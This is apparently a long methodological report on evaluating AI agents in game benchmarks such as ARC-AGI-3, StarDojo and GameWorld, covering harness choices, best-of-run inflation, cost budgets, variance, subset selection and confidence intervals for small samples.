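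A third set of 55 games, used for the foundation's competition, is fully private. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that an agent called Sarbloh scored 63.5% in one pass through the public games, but its official competition score was 16.53. Unfamiliar games and the time limit may each explain part of the drop. An earlier version of the agent took 8.2 hours to play 25 games. At that pace, 55 games would take about 18 hours, and the competition allows nine.

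### Keeping the better run

A developer can also raise a score by rerunning the games that went badly and keeping the better result. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of a full score on each of 25 games and scores zero otherwise. One pass gives an average of 15 full scores, or 60%. If the developer reruns the ten failures, six more succeed on average, and the total rises to 84% without any improvement in the agent.

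Sarbloh's results show the effect. Its average on the public games rose from 59.4% in a single pass to 72.5% when Banwait took the best score for each game across runs. Some of those runs used different versions of the agent, so luck may not explain the whole difference.

Notes can carry over between attempts as well. Agno, a software company, says its agent's 100% score on the public games came from "warm runs", in which the agent used what it had learned in earlier runs. This is a reasonable way to study learning over repeated attempts, but it doesn't measure how an agent copes with a new game. ARC Prize uses a single run for its official scores. sethkarten's *Continual Harness* also runs each public game once when comparing two harnesses with the same model.

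### Telling bad perception from bad planning

An agent that walks into a wall may have misread the screen or chosen a bad route. Its score doesn't distinguish between these causes, but an experimenter can give the agent an accurate description of the screen or a good route and see whether it still fails.

Banwait tested how input format and tools affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance on the first level of ls20, an ARC-AGI-3 game, with one attempt per condition. When the model received the grid as 4,096 numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write Python. The human baseline was about 10 actions.

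Banwait attributes more than 90% of the gain to better presentation of the grid, which is true if we count actions. By level score, the failed attempt earns 0, 12 actions earn (10 ÷ 12)², or 69%, and 6 actions reach the cap of 115%. Presentation then accounts for about 60% of the gain and code for the other 40%.

In a second test, on a harder level, the model used up all its actions when it had only screenshots. Given a written briefing on the objects, the rules and the layout, it finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model's planning was adequate and that perception was the problem. But the briefing also revealed the rules, and discovering those is most of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. The result shows that the model could plan once the game had been explained, but not whether it had previously failed to see the objects or failed to work out what they did.

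There is also direct evidence that strong models can manage without pictures. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 when it received grids as text and no screenshots. The agent could search files and run commands, so it could calculate where things were instead of recognising them in a long string of numbers.

Schema provides a cleaner test of planning. On one level of ls20, an agent without Schema's search tool had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded so far. It still needed 233 actions to finish, while the full version needed 65. Because the program was already accurate on the recorded moves, most of the extra actions probably came from poor planning.

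Zeng and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison on ten of the longest games with Claude Opus 4.8. The full harness scored 72.9%. Removing the search tool lowered the score to 59.2%, and removing the check against past moves lowered it to 62.3%. When the agent had to describe the game in prose instead of code, it scored 58.8%. Letting a plan continue after a surprise lowered the score most, to 52.4%.

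These losses add up to 59 points, but they aren't shares of the total because the parts depend on one another. For example, a search tool is of little use with a program that predicts badly. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, adds parts instead of removing them. The study starts with an agent that keeps its understanding in text, then adds a program, regular simplification of that program and exact checking, one after another. This shows what each part contributes given the ones before it, so a different order could give different results.

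In an open game world, an experimenter can vary the instruction instead. *PokeGym* (2026) changes how much guidance the agent gets, and finds that getting physically stuck is the main obstacle. If an agent still gets stuck when the instruction spells out the steps, a better plan is unlikely to help much. The same test in StarDojo could give the agent a written route to the right door in some runs and the door's exact position in others, which would show whether it fails to plan the journey or to find the door.

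### Should the harness be plain or tuned?

*ARC-AGI-3* argues for a plain harness because the benchmark is meant to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the software around it. The paper also argues that a general system shouldn't need help designed for a particular test. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35.

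The report treats this as evidence that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over to unseen games, but the evidence is mixed. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games used to design the harness, yet it helped enormously with TR87 and not at all with BP35. Later systems did much better on BP35, where Schema scored 62.9% with Opus 4.8 and 93.5% with Fable 5.

OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that its products preserve this reasoning. A harness that discards it tests the model under conditions that most users will never create. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people and models received the same prompt and list of actions. People, however, can remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

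Using the same plain harness for every model puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others. A model that keeps its plans in its private reasoning may lose nearly everything when that reasoning disappears, while one that writes careful notes may lose little. Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, and some of that gap may reflect how well each model works with it.

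The adapter harness contains no advice about the games, so Astra's 99.9% is good evidence of what the model can do under normal conditions of use. The Schema and AVO results, by contrast, show what a model and a well-designed system can achieve together, at least on games the designers could examine. Schema also helped Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, which is some evidence that it is useful more widely. At medium effort, Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic harness. At maximum effort the figures were 20.3 and 18.0, so the harness mattered much less when the model did more thinking of its own.

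More software around the agent doesn't always help. ARC Prize reports that the team behind the Duck, a winning entry in the first milestone of its competition, kept its harness simple and credited its gains to image input and better base models, not hand-built tools.

Since Astra's release, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score under separate labels. This is the right solution, although a feature that counts as part of the harness one year may be built into every model the next. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as they did with step-by-step reasoning.

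### What a report must state

Readers can only interpret a game-world score if the report gives:

- the exact model version and its reasoning effort;
- what each observation contained, including any text that described the game state;
- the available actions, how many fitted into one reply, and whether the step cap counted replies or moves;
- whether the game paused and, if it didn't, how long replies took;
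- what the agent could remember, which tools it could run, and whether it had notes from earlier attempts;
- the full prompt, including anything it revealed about the scoring;
- which games or tasks the agent played, and whether the harness's designers had seen them;
- how many runs there were, and whether the score is an average or the best of them;
- the cost.

Most of this can be stated briefly. For example, in StarDojo's best-known result, GPT-4.1 (version of 14 April 2025) received a 1280-by-720 screenshot and text covering a 7-by-7 square of tiles. It chose up to two of nine skills per step and had a record of one previous step. The game was paused between steps. The model succeeded in 38 of 300 runs.

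## Dividing a fixed budget between tasks, runs and steps

StarDojo-Lite's standard test, with 100 tasks and three runs of each, allows up to 16,740 steps per model. That would cost up to about $1,870 at the 11.2 cents per step estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2. If each reply took ten seconds, using every step would take more than 46 hours on a single copy of the game. Few teams can run the full test for every model, prompt and harness they want to compare, so they have to decide which tasks, runs and steps to cut.

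### What drives the cost

A run's cost is roughly the number of model calls multiplied by the cost of each call. Every call includes the instructions, a screenshot and whatever history the harness keeps, and in game tests this input is usually much longer than the model's reply. In GameWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with named actions averaged 4,866 input tokens and 86 output tokens per step. Ouyang and colleagues put the cost of one pass through all 170 tasks at $244.03 for that agent. The cheapest agent on their list, Qwen3-VL-Plus with keyboard and mouse controls, cost $4.99.

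The harness accounts for part of the cost. With keyboard and mouse controls, Sonnet received about 1,500 fewer tokens per step and cost $172.46, while its progress was only a point lower. Memory also adds tokens and time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the keyboard-and-mouse version of Qwen3-VL-235B a record of its last two steps instead of none, its input rose from 1,891 to 5,627 tokens per step. Each step took 12.8 seconds instead of 7.2, and progress fell from 30.3% to 28.7%.

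A harness that keeps the whole history costs even more. If each step adds 900 tokens and the model rereads everything at every step, a 100-step run takes about 4.5 million input tokens and a 200-step run about 18 million. Doubling the step cap therefore roughly quadruples the input, although providers' discounts for stored text reduce the added cost.

Token prices alone are a poor guide to the total cost. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass through several benchmarks with the OpenHands coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a Claude 5 model cost $715 and GPT-5.5 cost $760. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, they cost $1,305 and $122 respectively.

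Human baselines take people's time to collect. For GameWorld, two computer-science postgraduates played all 170 tasks under the agents' limit of 100 actions. The one new to the games succeeded at 55.3% of the tasks, and the one who had practised succeeded at 77.1%. Later models can be compared with the same baseline without repeating the human runs, but two people are too few to show how much players differ. When tasks are long, even a one-person baseline takes many hours. OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks take a median of 1.6 hours each, so one person would need roughly 170 hours to do them all.

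### More tasks or more runs?

A team with a budget of 300 runs could run 300 tasks once each, 100 tasks three times each or 30 tasks ten times each. The precision of the result depends on how much scores vary between tasks and between runs of the same task.

Each task has a true success rate, p, the share of runs the agent would complete if it repeated the task indefinitely. The between-task variance, B, measures how much p differs across tasks. Each run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, so scores on the same task have a variance of p(1 − p). This is zero if the agent always or never succeeds and 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. The run-to-run variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks.

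Averaging R runs of one task divides the run-to-run part by R, so the task's measured rate has a variance of B + W/R. Averaging over T independently chosen tasks divides that by T:

variance of the mean score = B/T + W/(T × R)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical gap between the measured score and the score on the whole pool of tasks. For a success rate s, B and W add up to s(1 − s), which is 0.111 for GPT-4.1's 12.7%. The score doesn't determine how this total is split between B and W, so the example assumes B = 0.06 and W = 0.051.

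| Tasks | Runs per task | B/T | W/(T × R) | Standard error, wider pool of tasks | Standard error, these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.00020 | 0.00017 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 3 | 0.00060 | 0.00017 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 30 | 10 | 0.00200 | 0.00017 | 4.7 points | 1.3 points |

All three plans use 300 runs, so the W term stays the same and only the number of tasks matters. Repeats can't remove the B term, so with 100 tasks, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 2.4 points, larger than the error from running 300 tasks once each.

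Published results suggest that the assumed W is, if anything, too high. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the full GameWorld test ten times with each of four agents, and the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. The tasks stayed the same, so only W contributes to this variation. Multiplying the squared standard deviations by 170 gives an average W of about 0.024, or 21% of the total variance, compared with 46% in the example. The same calculation for StarDojo's seven models gives about 39%.

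Run-to-run variation was also the smaller source of uncertainty in a coding test. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%.

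The B term measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of tasks. If a claim covers a list of N tasks and the team tests a random T of them, the term becomes (B/T) × (1 − T/N). For 300 of StarDojo's 1,000 tasks, this lowers the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.8. If the team tests every task on the list, the term is zero and only run-to-run variation remains, as in the table's last column. A claim about Stardew Valley in general still needs both terms, and neither accounts for any bias in how the designers picked the tasks.

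The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but one weakness can make an agent fail a whole group of similar tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates.

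To allow for such groups, B/T must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between their true success rates. If StarDojo-Lite's 100 tasks formed 25 groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier would be 2.5 and the standard error would rise from 2.8 to 4.1 points. Adding tasks about different activities therefore reduces the standard error more than adding tasks that ask for a different quantity of the same item.

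### When repeats are worth paying for

With only one run per task, a team can't separate B from W, but it doesn't have to repeat every task to do so. Running 20 tasks three times and another 240 once takes 300 runs and gives a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 for running 300 tasks once each.

More repeats make sense when new tasks are expensive to build. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per task:

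R = √[(W × cost of a new task) ÷ (B × cost of a run)]

With the example's values, if adding a task uses ten times as much of the budget as a run, the best number of runs per task is about three (√8.5). In StarDojo, a new task may need only a few lines of text, so one run is usually enough. More runs per task make sense in OSWorld 2.0 because its websites are built by hand.

Varying a task slightly between runs can be more useful than repeating it exactly. For question-based tests, *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends at least three variations of each question. In a game, a designer could change the weather, the starting position or the random seed. This tests whether the agent copes with small changes, but differences between starting states then contribute to the variation between runs.

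Reliability is the main reason to run the same task many times. Two measures describe it from opposite sides: pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with a 60% success rate and independent runs:

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%
- pass^3 = 0.6³ = 21.6%

With ten runs, pass@k is 99.99% and pass^k is 0.6%. The relevant measure depends on the consequences of a failure. Someone who can reload a saved game and try again cares about pass@k, while someone who leaves an agent to water the crops every day needs a high pass^k.

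An average score isn't enough to calculate pass@3 or pass^3. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of completing each task, and another always completes the same six tasks in ten and never completes the rest. Both average 60%. The first has the pass@3 and pass^3 shown above, but the second scores 60% on both.

To estimate these measures without bias, the team counts combinations of runs within each task, then averages the estimates over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36% for pass^2, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

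### Step caps as cut-off observations

A run that reaches a 150-step cap without success doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded with more steps. Suppose an agent searching the mines has a 0.1% chance of finding the ladder at each step. It will find the ladder within 150 steps in 14% of runs and within 1,000 steps in 63%. An agent stuck against a wall won't find it within either limit, but with a 150-step cap both agents will usually score zero.

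In games where death is permanent, such as NetHack, more steps can't help a run after the character dies, so a report should count deaths separately from runs that reached the step cap.

A curve showing the share of runs that had succeeded by each step is more informative than a single success rate, but it can't extend past the step cap. If some runs stop early because the money ran out, counting them as failures would make the agent look worse than it is. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study, avoids this by calculating the chance of success at each step among the runs still going. It works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how well the agent was doing.

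The timing of successes can suggest whether a higher cap would help. If many successes come just before the cap, the cap is probably too low. In MINEEXPLORER, Claude Opus 4.6's successful multi-hop runs took 107 steps on average, far below the cap of 1,800, so extra steps would probably have added few successes. A team could check directly by extending a random sample of failed runs. Extending ten of StarDojo's hard runs from 150 steps to 1,000 would use up to 8,500 more steps, about half the maximum for the whole standard test.

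### Equal steps, equal tokens or equal money

GameWorld gives every agent the same number of actions. GPT-5.2 succeeded at 20.6% of tasks and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning at 16.5%. Per step, Grok produced 23 times as many output tokens as GPT-5.2 but received less input, so their total token counts were similar (3,459 for Grok and 3,964 for GPT-5.2). One pass through the tasks cost $9.86 with Grok and $110.68 with GPT-5.2. For the price of one GPT-5.2 pass, Grok could attempt every task 11 times.

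Grok might then complete more tasks at least once over several attempts than GPT-5.2 does in a single attempt. That would matter to a user who can retry safely and tell which attempt worked, but not to one whose first attempt has to succeed.

Equal step limits are best for studying how well an agent uses each observation, provided that every harness defines a step the same way. Equal token limits account for long reasoning, but models divide text into tokens differently, and an output token usually costs more than an input token. Equal spending limits give a buyer the most useful comparison, although it can change whenever a provider changes its prices. Ouyang and colleagues date their prices to 7 March 2026. A team should fix one limit before the test and record the other two quantities, so readers can see what the agent gained from extra thinking or extra attempts.

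### Running fewer tasks

A benchmark with thousands of questions is easy to shorten. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, from 100 selected questions. Agent benchmarks often have only about 100 tasks, so there is less to cut.

Many of these methods use item response theory, which comes from the design of school and psychological tests. Its simplest version gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β:

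chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success, p, is 50%. The information the task gives about ability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%. One well-matched task thus gives about as much information as five tasks with a 5% chance of success. More detailed versions of this model allow for several abilities and for some tasks separating strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others.

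A team can use these estimates to choose one fixed subset for every agent. In adaptive testing, software picks each task based on the agent's earlier results, then uses the model to estimate the full score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared both approaches on a data-analysis agent, using a 519-question test that took about three hours to run. It fitted the methods to 287 earlier runs and tried them on 287 later ones. The table gives the average error against the full test, in percentage points.

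| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset spread across difficulty levels | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Adaptive testing that modelled several abilities was the most accurate method, but the company used the fixed subset because it was simpler to operate. The fixed subset also worked for five other families of agent. Conditions were favourable because there were hundreds of past runs of one gradually changing agent, whereas StarDojo's original results cover only seven models.

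*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a simpler rule on eight agent benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts had completed. On the seven benchmarks where enough tasks qualified, this removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking. Scores were harder to predict than ranks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the subset explained 90% of the variation in full scores when one agent was left out but only 65% when the harness was unfamiliar, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

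This rule wouldn't suit StarDojo-Lite. The seven original models completed no hard tasks and very few medium ones, so the rule would probably leave only easy tasks, and perhaps few of those. Ndzomga advises against the method when fewer than 10% of tasks fall in the middle range. SciCode, a coding benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65.

### Ending runs early

A team can also save money by stopping runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a small, fast program on more than 21,000 recorded runs to detect signs of success or failure, such as an agent repeating the same edit after the same error. Their system, EarlyEval, stops a run once the confidence of its prediction is high enough and records the predicted result.

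On SWE-bench Verified, this saved 26% of steps, and 95% of the predictions for stopped runs were right. The agents' success rates changed by an average of 1.1 points. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, it saved 17.7% of steps with harnesses it hadn't trained on, and success rates changed by 2.0 points. Only 69% of its predictions of success were right there, compared with 92% of its predictions of failure.

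Stopping only the apparent failures avoids those false successes, but it penalises agents that recover late. In one TerminalBench test with models new to the predictor, this approach lowered scores by an average of 2.0 points across 37 agents. Two of the three leading agents, both using Claude Opus 4.5, lost 3.6 and 4.6 points. This bias would be a serious problem in an open-ended game, where recovery from a bad start may be part of what the test measures. A state check can stop a run without relying on a prediction once the agent has met its goal or can no longer meet it, for example because the last day allowed for the task has passed.

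### Subsets chosen on old models

Most savings from subsets and adaptive tests depend on new agents behaving like old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods of estimating a new model's full score from up to 50 questions, using 19 question benchmarks. When the new models were similar to the old ones, fitting a regression to a random sample of questions gave 37% less error than simply averaging the sample. But none of the established methods consistently beat the simple average when the new models were stronger.

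*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern when methods learn from weaker models and predict the top 30% of models. Only one method did better than a random sample, and not clearly. It uses older models' results to predict the missing answers, then corrects the estimate using its errors on the random sample. Zhang and colleagues introduced it for this purpose and also found the gains modest.

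Item response theory helps explain why. An old model has a 50% success rate on a task well matched to its ability, but a new model whose ability is three units higher has a 95% success rate. Nearly every strong model will complete that task, so the task no longer helps to compare them. Ndzomga likewise found that sudden jumps in ability can make a subset out of date, although rankings on Terminal-Bench held up well over three and a half months of gradual change.

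When choosing tasks for computer-use agents, *cua-speedrun* (2026) leaves out one agent at a time. This is a weak check for this problem because the missing agent is often no stronger than the rest. *BayesAME* (2026) tests its adaptive method harder by holding out the ten best models and discarding the next 20%, which leaves a gap in ability between the models it learns from and those it predicts.

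Results from the new model are more useful than a longer history of results from old ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the benchmark scores of 27 newly released models from a few of each model's own scores and data from earlier models only. The median error fell by almost half with five scores from the new model instead of one, and by almost three-quarters with ten.

For a new agent that may be much stronger than its predecessors, the safest way to save steps is to run a random sample of tasks from each activity and difficulty level. The team can also save steps on StarDojo's hard tasks without historical data, by running each task once and repeating the set twice only if the agent completes at least one. If it completes none, this saves up to 5,100 of the 16,740 steps, but leaves 17 failed runs instead of 51 as evidence that the tasks are beyond the agent.

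## Working out what a small set of results can support

Tan and colleagues report success rates of 12.7 ± 0.6% for GPT-4.1 and 10.7 ± 0.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on StarDojo-Lite. The published results can't show which model is better at Stardew Valley because the ± leaves out most of the uncertainty, even though the two ranges don't overlap.

### What the ± covers

Each model attempted the same 100 tasks three times. The only whole numbers that fit the published figures are 13, 13 and 12 completed tasks for GPT-4.1, and 11, 11 and 10 for Gemini. The 0.6 is the standard deviation of each model's three totals. It measures how much the score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks, not how much it would vary with a different set of 100 tasks, which might suit Gemini better.

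Three passes are also too few to measure a standard deviation well. If totals follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.6 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8, 10 and 13 tasks in its three passes, so its best pass matched GPT-4.1's best. Pooling all seven models gives a standard deviation of 1.7 points per pass. If that is the true figure for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the 2-point gap has a standard error of 1.4, and luck could explain it even on these exact tasks. Detecting a true 2-point gap with 80% probability would take about 12 passes per model.

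### Allowing for the choice of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool. This early guide to the statistics of language-model tests recommends reporting the standard error for the whole pool. The total score doesn't reveal how the variation splits between tasks and runs, but it does set two limits on that figure:

- If every run is an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the standard error is √(0.127 × 0.873 ÷ 300) = 1.9 points.
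- If the agent always wins or always loses a given task, repeats add nothing, and the standard error is √(0.127 × 0.873 ÷ 100) = 3.3 points.

Treating the 300 runs as 300 separate tasks gives the lower figure, but Miller warns against this. The right method is to average the three runs of each task, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. GPT-4.1's nearly identical passes suggest that its true standard error is close to 3.3. It would be 2.9 if the model's variation were split between tasks and runs in the same proportion as the average for the seven models.

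A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a large sample, it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. GPT-4.1's interval is therefore 8.9–16.4% at the narrowest and 6.1–19.2% at the widest, and Gemini's score lies inside both.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, which here is between 2.6 and 4.5 points. Even with the smaller figure, the interval runs from a 3-point lead for Gemini to a 7-point lead for GPT-4.1.

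Reported uncertainty is often too small in other tests as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too low.

### Comparing agents task by task

Because both agents played the same tasks, an analyst can compare them more precisely with a paired comparison. The analyst subtracts one agent's success rate from the other's on each task, then calculates the standard error of those differences. A task that is equally hard for both agents contributes a difference of zero, so shared difficulty no longer adds noise.

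This helps more when the agents' results are more similar. If the correlation between GPT-4.1's and Gemini's task scores were 0.5, the upper limit on the standard error of the gap between them would fall from 4.5 points to 3.2.

A paired analysis needs the results for each task, but the published category totals are enough to calculate the greatest precision it could achieve. GPT-4.1 had eight more successes than Gemini across farming, crafting, exploration and combat, and two fewer in social tasks. The estimate would be most precise if those ten successes fell on ten different tasks and the models tied on the other 90. The paired standard error would then be 1.0 point, and the 95% interval would still just include zero. Any further disagreement between the models would widen the interval.

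These 600 runs therefore can't settle the ranking at the usual 95% level, no matter how the successes were distributed. With a paired standard error of 3.2 points on 100 tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point gap would take about 2,000 tasks, twice the number in the full StarDojo set.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help when results are less sparse. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the gap. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each problem lowers it further, to between 2 and 4.

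Averaging repeated runs helps so much because comparing agents on the same tasks removes most of the noise from task difficulty. The remaining noise comes mainly from randomness in individual runs, which averaging can reduce. One run per task is usually the best use of a budget for estimating a single score, but several runs per task may be better for comparing two similar agents, such as the same model with and without a longer memory.

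An analyst should also check whether one task is responsible for the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, in which a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Recalculating the gap with each task left out in turn would expose such a case.

### One success in nine, and none in 51

Tan and colleagues report GPT-4.1's single success in nine easy combat runs as 11.1 ± 19.3%, a range that extends below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. The model failed all 51 runs on the 17 hard tasks, and they report this as 0.0 ± 0.0%, as if there were no uncertainty.

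The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples are approximately normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that this interval is unreliable when the sample is small or the success rate is near 0 or 100%. In the paper's simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than necessary.

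| Method | 1 success in 9 runs | 0 successes in 51 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −9% to 32% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2% to 44% | 0% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian | 2.5% to 44.5% | 0.05% to 6.8% |
| Exact | 0.3% to 48% | 0% to 7.0% |

All three better methods give intervals for GPT-4.1's success rate on easy combat tasks that run from almost zero to nearly half. Even these intervals are too narrow for a claim about easy combat in general, because they treat nine runs of three tasks as nine independent tests. If results within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the nine runs would carry about as much information as four or five independent ones.

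For the hard tasks, an analyst usually wants only an upper limit on the success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 5.7% would still fail 51 independent runs in a row 5% of the time, so a rate of about 6% remains plausible. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. But if GPT-4.1 would either always succeed or always fail at each hard task, the test contains only 17 independent results, and the limit rises to 16%. The results are good evidence that GPT-4.1 rarely completes such tasks, but they do little to show that it never could.

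### Tasks that share a game

GPT-5.2 completed 35 of GameWorld's 170 tasks, or 20.6%. If the tasks were independent, the standard error would be √(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 170) = 3.1 points. But the tasks come from only 34 games, and an agent that can't time a jump in Flappy Bird will probably fail several of that game's five tasks, so the true standard error is probably larger.

With five tasks per game, the adjustment for related tasks multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 4ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results within a game. Qiu measured very different correlations in two other benchmarks, which give an idea of the possible range:

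| Correlation within a group | Where it comes from | Standard error for GPT-5.2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent tasks | 3.1 points | 14.5–26.7% |
| 0.04 | Bug reports from the same software project | 3.3 points | 14.0–27.1% |
| 0.5 | Assumed for illustration | 5.4 points | 10.1–31.1% |
| 0.74 | Maths problems made from the same template | 6.2 points | 8.5–32.7% |

Tasks in one game share controls, graphics and rules, so they are probably more like problems written from one template than bugs from one software project. Anyone with the task-level results could measure how strongly results on different tasks are correlated. In reading comprehension tests, where several questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping could triple the standard error.

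A common way to correct for this is to resample whole groups from the results and record how much the average changes. This works poorly with few groups, and StarDojo's five categories are too few. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from only ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With 40 bug reports from two projects, that fell to 53%. Estimating the correlation from earlier results instead raised it to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores.

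### What ten repeats of GameWorld establish

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole of GameWorld ten times with two open models, Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-235B, each with both kinds of control. The table gives the average and standard deviation across the ten repeats.

| Model | Control | Success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Keyboard and mouse | 12.7 ± 1.2% | 30.9 ± 1.1% |
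| Qwen3-VL-30B | Named actions | 12.5 ± 1.3% | 30.7 ± 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Keyboard and mouse | 13.8 ± 0.7% | 30.4 ± 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Named actions | 13.6 ± 1.4% | 30.1 ± 0.5% |

These results show that GameWorld scores are repeatable for agents like these. At a standard deviation of 1.2 points, two single passes by the same agent would usually differ by less than 3.3 points. Ten passes also allow finer comparisons on these exact tasks. With keyboard and mouse, the larger model's success rate is 1.1 points higher, with a standard error of 0.4, so it probably completes slightly more of them, but its average progress is no better.

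The repeated passes can't show how either model would do on other games. Even after ten passes, the larger model's 13.8% success rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points as an estimate for a wider pool of tasks, and that figure treats tasks from the same game as independent. The repeats also cover only one model family, with success rates between 12% and 14%. A stronger agent that succeeds at many tasks about half the time could vary more between passes.

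An agent can also have a steady average score but unreliable results on individual tasks. *GameWorld* reports that most of the variation came from a few games, including Wordle and Hextris. *AgentLens* (2026) found a more extreme case when it ran a coding test five times with the same agent. Of the 32 test scenarios, 16 passed in some runs and failed in others, but the gains and losses offset each other, so the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

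Tests outside games show similar variation between passes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten passes for each of 12 set-ups. The best and worst passes of a single set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random.

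In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the problem. Runs of a game agent can diverge in the same way, since one early wrong turn can put the character on a different map.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply only to claims about the same 500 tasks. Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of passes, because it changes the agent being tested. Miller points out that it can also turn a task the agent wins half the time into one it always wins or always loses, and more passes can't reduce this variation between tasks.

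### Two students as a human baseline

Of GameWorld's 170 tasks, the student new to the games completed 94 (55.3%), the practised student 131 and the best agent 36.

The choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain the 34-point gap between the agent and the novice. The gap's standard error is about 8.5 points even if results within a game have a correlation of 0.5. But that standard error covers only the choice of tasks, not differences between novices.

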